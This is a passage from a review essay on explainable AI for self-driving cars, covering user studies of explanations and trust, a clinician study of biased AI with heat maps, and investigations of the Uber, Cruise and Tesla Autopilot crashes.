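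Nguyen and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well a heat map matched a human-drawn box and how often people judged the image correctly. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But only about two people judged each image with each kind of explanation, so the data were noisy and would hide a moderate relationship.

The HIVE experiments used different tasks and found the same lack of correlation. Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each, covering Grad-CAM and three kinds of model built to be interpretable. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. In a harder task, they saw explanations for four possible answers, without the species names, and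 had to choose the correct one. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Participants had little bird expertise and could not see the species names, so a birdwatcher might do better. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for presenting one type of interpretable model differently from how it works. Neither limitation accounts for the Grad-CAM result. These explanations were least useful when the system was wrong, which is when a safety driver most needs them.

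Nevertheless, the participants valued explanations. For a high-risk use such as driving, they said they would choose a system that didn't explain itself over one that did only if it were, on average, at least 10.9% more accurate. These answers to a hypothetical question are a poor basis for designing cars, since a less accurate car could injure people.

Unlike these studies, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varied the accuracy of the explanations, in a preregistered experiment with 200 people. Participants learned to predict how a simulated AI classified line graphs, using highlighted sections of each graph as explanations. The highlighting overlapped with the section that determined the answer by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group.

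People made worse predictions when explanations were 70% correct than when they were fully correct, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Correctness therefore matters, though a small improvement in a faithfulness score may make no difference to users. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to how well they predicted only when the explanations were fully correct, so asking users whether they understand a flawed explanation is a poor test of whether they do.

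*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that automatic scores for counterfactual explanations matched people's ratings only weakly. Even close agreement would have shown only that the scores predict which explanations people like, not which ones help them. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that users could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones when a system answered questions about documents and marked the evidence on the page. They could read the marked text and check the answer themselves. Passengers can't check a car's braking decision this way once it has happened.

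### How often researchers test with people

Most explainability papers include no such test, although estimates vary widely. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject in a database search. Only 253 had a title or abstract that mentioned human evaluation in terms such as "user feedback", and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers found, had tested an explanation with people.

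The true figure must be higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", the usual name for such a test. Suh and colleagues also cite Nauta and colleagues' review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in five of those included a test with users, and one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, such as a few persuasive examples.

A more recent estimate falls in between. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found user studies in 11% and claims of faithfulness testing in 56%. The model's answers matched the researchers' in 88% of a small sample. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

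The number of user studies also doesn't measure their quality. In a test of the heat-map method *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people compared four maps and chose the one that gave "the clearest and most accurate explanation". They could judge which map was clearest, but they could not have known which was most accurate, because they had no information about what the network had used.

### The case for giving up on post-hoc explanation

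Some researchers conclude that better testing won't be enough. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a paper by nearly 50 researchers, argue that the field rests on five false assumptions:

- people need to understand an algorithm in order to trust it;
- AI systems reason in much the same way as people;
- knowledge comes mainly from computation on data;
- AI systems can produce reliable knowledge without continuing checks by experts;
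- explanations bring users' trust to the right level.

In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing respiratory failure, advice from a biased AI system, given with explanations, reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias and so failed as a safeguard, but the bad advice alone could account for the drop in accuracy.

Afroogh and colleagues also argue that using a simple model, M₂, to explain a black box, M₁, is either unnecessary or never complete. If M₂ matches M₁ completely, M₁ was already understandable without it. Otherwise, explaining the gap between them requires a third model, M₃, then a fourth, and so on without end. They propose that experts instead verify what AI systems do, much as doctors rely on clinical trials of paracetamol although no one fully understands how it works.

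The regress argument is the weakest part of the case. An engineer can measure how often M₂ agrees with M₁, and in which situations it fails, without building a third model. The argument also doesn't apply to tests on the network itself, and neither does Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another. The critique is narrower than its title suggests, because it concerns post-hoc explanations meant to win users' trust and accepts that the same tools can help developers with debugging. It is therefore a much stronger objection to a display meant to reassure passengers than to a heat map used by an engineer.

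Oh (2024) gives the best reply to the broader charge in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, which was published before the critique. Oh argues that science often advances through simplified models, and that an approximate explanation can give real understanding if its users acknowledge its limits and test it against evidence. On this view, a heat map is a hypothesis for an engineer to test. The husky experiment supports this view, because imperfect heat maps helped people work out how a network behaved.

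In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model doesn't establish how the world works. For example, a pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as lower risk. A faithful explanation would have correctly shown that the model used asthma as a reason to lower its risk estimate, but a doctor who concluded that asthma protects people would have been wrong.

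Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, want to reform the field rather than replace it. They ask researchers to define what an explanation is for, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, name a real use, and evaluate the explanation with its intended users. They reject "helps trust" as too vague a purpose. Reform is a better response to the evidence than abandoning explanations, because the experiments show that some explanations help with some tasks.

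### What a convincing driving test would contain

If a carmaker says that a display with messages such as "approaching stopped vehicle" helps safety drivers take over in time, it should first restate this as a claim that a test could disprove. For example, it could predict that drivers with the display will prevent more of the planner's mistakes than drivers without it, and won't take over more often when nothing is wrong.

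Engineers would then test whether the messages are faithful. They would take many recorded scenes, including some where the planner made a mistake, change only the stated cause in each scene, and check whether the planned path changed as the message implied. If it didn't, a study with drivers could still show that the display was useful, but the company could not claim that it was useful because it explained the planner.

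The study should use trained safety drivers, because online volunteers lack their skills and habits. It should start in a simulator, where a late reaction hurts no one. The driving system's mistakes would have to be as rare as they are on the road, or the drivers would stay unusually alert. The study would therefore need long sessions and many drivers, which makes it expensive. Some of the mistakes should be of kinds the drivers had not seen in training.

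The company would randomly assign drivers to one of four displays: no message, a plain warning tone, the real messages, or messages taken from other scenes. It would record how many mistakes each group prevented, how quickly they reacted and how often they took over needlessly. If the tone worked as well as the real messages, the drivers would have needed only a warning. If messages from other scenes worked just as well, the display would be helping by keeping drivers alert, not by telling them about the planner.

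## How explanations change the trust of passengers and drivers

Most experiments on explanations in cars measure how much people say they trust the car, not how many of its mistakes they can catch. Trust is easier to measure, but a rise in trust is hard to interpret because an explanation can make people more confident in a car without helping them notice its mistakes.

### How researchers measure trust

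*Look who's talking now*, a 2019 simulator study by Du, Haspiel and colleagues, cites a widely used definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. After each ride, participants filled in a standard trust questionnaire, rating the car from 1 to 7 on competence, predictability, dependability, responsibility, reliability and faith.

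One rating after a ride can't show how trust changed during it, so some researchers ask about trust more often. *When2Talk* (2026) is an experiment on when an in-car voice assistant should speak. After every event, participants answered four questions, including whether they trusted the assistant's decision to speak immediately, wait or stay silent.

Two measures of trust can also give different results. Du and colleagues asked participants to rank the rides and to rate them on a questionnaire. Participants ranked the car that asked permission before acting above the one that gave no explanation, but they did not rate it significantly higher. The researchers suggest that participants' idea of trust may have differed from the one the questionnaire measured.

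Reliance is what people do with the car, such as watching the road or taking over. Takeover counts are hard to interpret unless researchers know whether each takeover was necessary. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025), any takeover was unnecessary because the simulated car could complete the whole route without an error. The participants didn't know this and were told to stay ready to take over. Such an experiment can reveal too little trust but not too much, because the car never makes a mistake that a trusting driver could miss. The researchers also promised participants $5 for a trip without accidents or traffic violations, because it is difficult to make people take crashing seriously in a simulator.

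Researchers have also looked for signs of fear without asking people how they feel. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tracked passengers' eyes in a virtual-reality car and found no significant link between anxiety and where people looked or how fast their eyes moved. However, they defined normal gaze using only one person, who was one of the researchers. Facial expressions may not reveal fear either, judging by the title of another study, *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025). Researchers still need to ask people how they feel and to record their behaviour separately.

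### Why more trust is not the goal

In an invented example, a planner proposes 200 manoeuvres to a safety driver, who can accept each one or take over. Of these, 180 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, the driver accepts 70% of the right manoeuvres and 70% of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 85% of each.

| | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Needless takeovers | Mistakes prevented |
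|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 126 of 180 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 54 | 6 |
| With explanations | 153 of 180 (85%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 27 | 3 |

A simple measure of her judgement is

P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong)

which is 0 in both rows. She trusts the planner more but is no better at telling its good decisions from its bad ones.

This can be hard to see from her overall score. The number of decisions she handles correctly rises from 132 to 156, but only because the planner is usually right and she now accepts more of its proposals. If she accepted all of them, she would score 180 but prevent none of the planner's mistakes.

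The explanations prevent 27 needless takeovers but lead the driver to miss three more mistakes. They therefore do more harm than good if a missed mistake is more than nine times as bad as a needless takeover. A needless takeover usually wastes a few seconds, while a missed mistake can kill someone. An explanation that improved the driver's judgement might instead raise her acceptance of right decisions to 85% and lower her acceptance of wrong ones to 40%.

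An experiment can detect this difference only if the car sometimes makes mistakes. In the studies by Du and colleagues, Omeiza and colleagues, and Kaufman and colleagues, discussed below, the car always drove properly. Their results show how explanations affect people's confidence in a car that drives well, but not whether explanations help people notice a car's mistakes.

### What to tell a driver, and when

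In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) divided 64 students among four versions of a simulated car that braked automatically to avoid collisions. Just before braking, the car played a "how" message ("Car is braking"), a "why" message ("Obstacle ahead"), both, or neither. The students did the rest of the driving themselves, so the researchers could also measure how safely they drove.

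Students who heard only the "how" message strayed over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both messages. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they neglected the steering, which was still their job. If so, an accurate message caused overreliance. But straying over the edge was the only one of six safety measures to show a significant effect, and testing six makes a chance result more likely.

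Messages that gave the reason also led drivers to rate the car more highly on qualities such as intelligence and reliability. Koo and colleagues also report that the combined message, although the safest, made drivers feel worst, but their figures are inconsistent with this. They state that higher scores mean more positive feelings, yet the average is 15.57 for the group they describe as least positive and 11.75 for the most positive. Either the description or the scoring direction must be wrong, so this study is poor evidence that drivers dislike the safest message.

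Du and colleagues tested the timing of explanations. Their 32 participants took four rides in a simulated driverless car that slowed, stopped, changed lanes or took another route in response to unexpected events. On one ride, the car gave no explanations. On each of the others, it either explained seven seconds before acting, explained within a second after acting, or announced its plan and then asked for permission.

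Trust was highest when the car explained its action before taking it. But averaged across the before and after conditions, trust was not significantly higher with an explanation than without one. Anxiety did not change significantly in any condition. Asking permission may have hurt the car's image, since people thought the car that asked was less intelligent than the car that explained and then acted.

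Some of the timing effect may come from differences between the events. For instance, the car that explained in advance slowed behind an oversized vehicle, while the car that explained afterwards changed lanes to avoid a truck that had stopped abruptly. The second event may have been more alarming. A car can give seven seconds' notice of a new route but not of emergency braking, when passengers may most want to know what is happening.

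### Showing passengers what the car detects

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested explanations on real roads, using mixed reality to add graphics to what passengers saw. The graphics showed what the car perceived, what it was paying attention to, or both, and appeared either constantly or only in risky traffic.

In one study, showing passengers what the car perceived, "even without explaining the underlying causes", improved their trust, sense of safety and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental burden. According to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), these passengers preferred explanations in risky situations to constant information. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues describe a dataset that members of the same team later built to study when passengers want explanations.

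A display of detected objects lets a passenger check that the car has noticed a cyclist, but it doesn't explain the car's actions, so it can reassure people too much. In Motional's track test, a screen that showed only detections could have displayed the cyclist the planner was ignoring and strengthened the safety driver's mistaken belief.

### Explanations that reveal mistakes

An autonomous vehicle's perception system sometimes makes labelling errors, such as calling a car a van, that don't make the vehicle drive any worse. Omeiza and colleagues tested whether passengers are better off not hearing about such errors. Their 39 participants each took three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes, during which a voice named nearby objects and gave reasons for the vehicle's actions.

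On one ride, the messages were vague, calling pedestrians "road users" and everything from bicycles to cars "vehicles", so that mislabelled objects would go unnoticed. On the other two rides, the messages were specific, and the researchers made 1 of 22 wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 wrong on the other. One wrong message gave a "switched off" traffic light as the reason for moving, when the light was green. None of the errors affected the driving.

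Passengers rated their feelings from 1 to 7 and pressed a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. The table gives averages.

| Messages | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

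Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride where half the messages were wrong than on either of the other rides. One passenger complained that they had wanted to look at the buildings but had to check the car's decisions instead.

Passengers felt almost equally safe with mostly correct specific explanations and with vague ones (averages of 4.93 and 4.89, not a significant difference). The abstract of an earlier version, *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), overstates this difference. It says that passengers felt safer with specific explanations when errors were minimal, and less safe with vague ones. The abstract of the published version says only that vague explanations did not make passengers feel safer.

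An even earlier paper on two of the rides, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), concludes in its abstract that vague and specific explanations had "similar positive effects" on perceived safety and anxiety. But no one took a ride without explanations, so the experiment can't show that either kind had a positive effect. The researchers left out that comparison because earlier studies had already shown benefits from explanations, including placebo explanations that give no useful information. The placebo finding is a good reason to include a placebo, because it suggests that passengers can feel better without learning anything about the car.

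Passengers' low anxiety on the ride with vague explanations is useful to designers, but it should also concern regulators, because vague messages could keep passengers calm however many objects the car mislabelled. This was harmless in the simulator, where the errors could not affect the driving. Passengers in a real car that mislabelled half the things it mentioned would have good reason to be anxious.

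### Identical driving, lower ratings

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) found in *What Did My Car Say?* that wrong explanations can lower people's opinion of the driving itself. In their online study, 232 people each watched videos of a simulated driverless car in nine situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a vehicle cutting in, with three versions of each.

The car drove identically in all three versions. In one, its explanation was correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In another, it stated the right action but the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. In the third, both were wrong, so the car might announce that it was merging right when it was slowing down.

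| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Most people would have preferred to take control even when the explanations were correct. When both parts of the explanation were wrong, confidence in the driving dropped by about another half point if the announced action would have caused a crash.

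Viewers may have been reasonable to lose confidence in the driving, although Kaufman and colleagues call this surprising because the driving never changed. Viewers can learn little from a video of 10 to 30 seconds about how a car will handle the next street, and a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may misjudge where the next pedestrian will go. If the error came from the perception system, the viewer has learned something important about the car. But a passenger can't tell whether it came from there or from a separate program that writes the messages, in which case the car may have recognised the pedestrian correctly.

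The effect may be larger or smaller in real rides. Participants saw correct and incorrect versions of the same events, which made the errors easier to notice. Their average age was 23.6, many were probably students, and they had only seen the car on a screen when they chose whether to rely on it.

### Heat maps did not protect clinicians

In these driving studies, bad explanations reduced people's trust in a car that drove well. Explanations could also lead people to accept bad decisions. Kaufman and colleagues cite some research in which explanations increased this overreliance and some in which they reduced it. A medical experiment, larger than the driving studies, used an AI system that was sometimes wrong.

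*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the study of 457 clinicians that Afroogh and colleagues cite in their critique of explainable AI. The clinicians were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps with the predictions.

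Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps.

The heat maps therefore recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, but this improvement was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The maps may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up the whole loss. The experiment does not show that heat maps made clinicians rely more on the biased model.

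The heat maps failed even though they showed signs of bias. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the map could have asked why the model was using bone density to diagnose a lung infection. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand the explanation and what it is communicating.

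Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. This experiment tested suggestions, not explanations, and real products may be wrong less often. But it shows that an AI system's answer can strongly influence even experts, and an explanation would have to counteract that influence.

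### When people notice a bad explanation

Kaufman and colleagues argue that ordinary people can spot errors in driving explanations because most know what cars, pedestrians and red lights look like, whereas spotting an error in a diagnosis takes training. They also cite research by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to believe a system even when its explanations were wrong.

A passenger can check only part of a car's explanation by looking out of the window. If the message is "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road," she can feel the car brake and see the pedestrian, but she can't see whether the pedestrian caused the braking. If the car braked for a shadow while a pedestrian happened to be crossing, the message would still match everything she could observe.

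The driving experiments tested only errors that passengers could see or feel. They therefore show that people notice implausible explanations, but not whether they notice unfaithful ones, which misrepresent how the model reached its decision. Only counterfactual tests on the model itself can expose unfaithful explanations.

People have to pay attention to notice even a visible error. Participants in these studies were watching the road and expected questions afterwards, whereas a passenger on the way to work may be looking at a phone. Passengers are least likely to check routine messages, which could create a false impression of reliability before anything unusual happens.

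### What moves trust on real rides

Kaufman and colleagues note that Tesla and Waymo already use displays to communicate with people in their cars. The effect of such a display on trust in a robotaxi is hard to isolate, because passengers see the display and experience the driving at the same time. A company could measure this effect by randomly varying the display between rides, including an uninformative placebo, and comparing passengers' trust, requests to stop and how often they ride again.

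Surveys suggest that other people's behaviour strongly affects trust. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) analyses a survey about driverless taxis in full operation. About 66% of respondents agreed that the taxis were safe, and similar shares trusted the technology's reliability and found it understandable. More than 76% agreed that seeing more people use the taxis increased their trust. Respondents also said that friends' and relatives' use of the taxis influenced their decisions.

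People can misjudge what changes their minds, so these answers are weaker evidence than an experiment. If other people's use of the service does increase riders' trust, that can be reasonable, because a service with frequent crashes would probably lose customers. But riders who copy one another can all make the same mistake, and a service's popularity is little evidence about rare, serious failures.

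Passengers' previous experience with automated cars probably also affects how they respond to explanations. Only 2 of the 39 people in Omeiza and colleagues' study had been in an automated car before, both for research. Such experiments mostly measure first impressions, and a message that reassures someone on a first ride may be tiresome after many rides. Researchers would learn more by questioning the same people before their first ride and again after several months than by comparing regular riders with people who have never ridden. That comparison wouldn't settle the question, because people who already trust the cars are more likely to ride in them.

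Blind and low-vision passengers have long experience of trusting drivers they can't monitor. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), those interviewed about fully automated vehicles described trust as a "faith" that was already part of their daily travel. "You hand over absolute trust, with your life," one said. But their trust had limits, and the paper concludes that consistent behaviour and timely explanations were critical to keeping it. A screen showing detected objects wouldn't help many of these passengers much, so the car also needs to give this information by voice.

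### What a passenger who cannot intervene is owed

A passenger with no controls can't correct the car's mistakes, so an explanation should not leave her feeling responsible for watching it. Her safety depends on the car and the company that runs it. When she decides whether to get in, evidence about how safely the company's cars drive would help her more than any explanation during the ride.

During a ride, the company should give passengers accurate notice of unusual manoeuvres, in advance where possible and in a form they can see or hear. It should also give them a way to end the ride safely and reach a person who can help. It doesn't need to tell them everything. If the car mistakes a van for a bus but still drives correctly, passengers can do nothing useful with that information. Omeiza and colleagues recommend explanation systems that adapt to the needs of different groups, which would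 let engineers see the error even if passengers did not.

Simplifying an explanation becomes deception if the company uses vague words to hide something that would make a reasonable passenger get out. The company can leave out that the car mislabelled a van, but it would be deceiving passengers if it hid that the car often failed to recognise pedestrians. If a car brakes hard on an empty road and nobody yet knows why, the honest message is that the cause is unknown. Blaming a shadow might calm the passenger, but it would be a guess.

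## Reconstructing what the vehicle saw after a crash

A company can tell a passenger that it doesn't yet know why the car braked, but after a serious crash someone has to find out why the car acted as it did. Much of the literature on explainable driving is based on the assumption that this requires a model that can generate explanations of its own decisions. That assumption can be checked against four American cases from 2018 to 2026, which show what evidence investigators, courts and regulators used.

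### How an investigation proceeds

Investigators start by preserving evidence, before the car overwrites its data or the company updates its software. They need the sensor recordings, the system's outputs, the exact software version and the map the car was using. They also need records of what people did, such as cabin video, phone records and messages from remote staff.

Investigators then line up the recordings against the moment of impact and list, for each fraction of a second, what the system detected, where it expected each object to go and what path it planned. Where two devices recorded the same thing, they can check one recording against the other.

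A replay shows these recorded outputs again. In a rerun, engineers feed the recorded sensor data back into the software and can change one factor, such as the software version, to see what the system would have done instead. But if the car did not brake in the recording and the changed software brakes four seconds before impact, the later frames no longer match where the car would have been. A rerun can show when braking would have started, but engineers need a simulation to estimate what would have followed.

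How much a log can reveal depends on the system's design.

| Design | What the log can contain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Modular system | Named objects, their predicted paths, the car's planned path | Why the detector gave an object that name |
| Planner with a concept bottleneck | Concept scores and the planned path | Whether the scores carry information their names don't convey |
| End-to-end model | Sometimes only images and a path | Which objects the model registered and what it expected them to do |
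| Driving VLA | Images, a path and perhaps a reasoning trace | Whether the path depended on the text |

In a review of how to test autonomous vehicles, Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) place data logging in a system-management layer, where AI plays little part. They also report that end-to-end learning is becoming predominant in planning. A vehicle can therefore have a conventional, well-understood logger but a planner that produces few meaningful intermediate results to save.

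### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed what the system had computed. The first detection came from radar, and the later classifications came from lidar, a laser scanner.

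| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
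| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

To estimate how fast an object is moving, and in which direction, a system needs its position at two times:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, so after each change it had only one position from which to predict the object's path. It usually treated the object as stationary at first. If the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" persisted, it predicted that the object would travel along its lane. Herzberg was walking across the lanes, so both predictions were wrong. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

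The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres, but this also delayed necessary braking. The system also did not brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe. After the second had passed, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

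Records also contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the system's tablet. The tablet had recorded no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash, and a streaming service's records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Cabin video showed her looking down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before.

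Uber later reran the crash data on software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the new version would have classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The rerun doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the earlier positions, because the new software contained other changes. Uber also ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied.

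Volvo simulated its own automatic braking, which Uber had switched off while its system was driving. The Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators, removing a second operator from the cars, and disabling Volvo's braking without fully replacing it. Streetsblog SF (2019) reported that prosecutors had not charged the company, which settled with Herzberg's family. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

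The NTSB used logs, video and company records to establish who had failed and how, without having to explain why the classifier mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. Classifiers make mistakes, and the more serious design failure was that the system discarded evidence that she was moving towards the car's path when it changed her label.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) filed a two-part investigation report with California's utilities regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's conduct, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car did.

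Exponent's engineers reviewed the recorded data frame by frame in Cruise's viewing tool and interviewed Cruise staff. The car's software inferred which side had been hit from where it had last tracked nearby objects. The woman was so close to the front of the car that only her raised leg was in view of the relevant lidar sensors. The software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

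A side impact triggered a manoeuvre to stop in the outermost lane, rather than the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on. It stopped only after the wheels' unequal rotation put it into a degraded mode. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault, so a search for broken parts would not have revealed the cause.

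Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the taxi gained 8 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a neural network predicted that she would be gone before the taxi arrived. She did leave the lane in time, but the higher speed left less time to react when she was thrown back into it. The log contains the prediction, but not what in the scene led the network to make it.

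Exponent and Koopman agree on the timing but judge the car differently. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had begun to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. It sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent argues that a reasonable human driver, who needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to an expected hazard, would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the industry promotes its cars as having superhuman reactions. No one can decide from the log whether to hold the car to a human standard or to the standard a computer could meet.

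Company messages and interviews, not vehicle data, revealed what Cruise did next. According to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met state and federal regulators the next day. Staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise told some city agencies about the dragging but did not point it out to NHTSA or the California Department of Motor Vehicles in those meetings. Koopman notes that the company's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted it.

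California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, according to NHTSA, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. This conclusion deserves some caution because the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors. Smith (2024), in a commentary for a Stanford law centre, points out that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

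Fortune (2024) reported that Quinn Emanuel's investigators could not fully reconstruct what Cruise's remote assistance staff had seen. According to a Cruise employee's interview notes, one remote worker saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood". By the time the investigators learned of that worker and a colleague, Cruise had made mass layoffs. One of the two declined an interview and the other did not respond. A recording of their screens and of what they reported to colleagues could have supplied the missing evidence.

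### Benavides v. Tesla, 2025

Investigators of the Uber and Cruise crashes received the vehicle data from the companies. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the injured man and the family of the woman who died had to recover some of the car's data themselves. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged, when he bent down for a phone he had dropped. According to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

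Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but a forensic expert they hired recovered it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*. Electrek reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending.

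McGee admitted fault, and Tesla's lawyers argued that the plaintiffs had concocted a story blaming the car. His admission could establish his own responsibility but could not rule out Tesla's. A verdict does not set out the jurors' reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much the recovered data influenced them. The Chamber's brief opposes any legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", which suggests that part of the appeal concerns what Tesla should have built. A court can decide that question without knowing which features of the parked SUV a neural network missed.

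As the dispute over the data shows, a carmaker may control the best evidence against itself, and plaintiffs who can't afford a forensic expert may have to accept the company's word about what data exists. An explainable model would not help them if the company did not hand over the model's explanations.

### Waymo and school buses, 2025 to 2026

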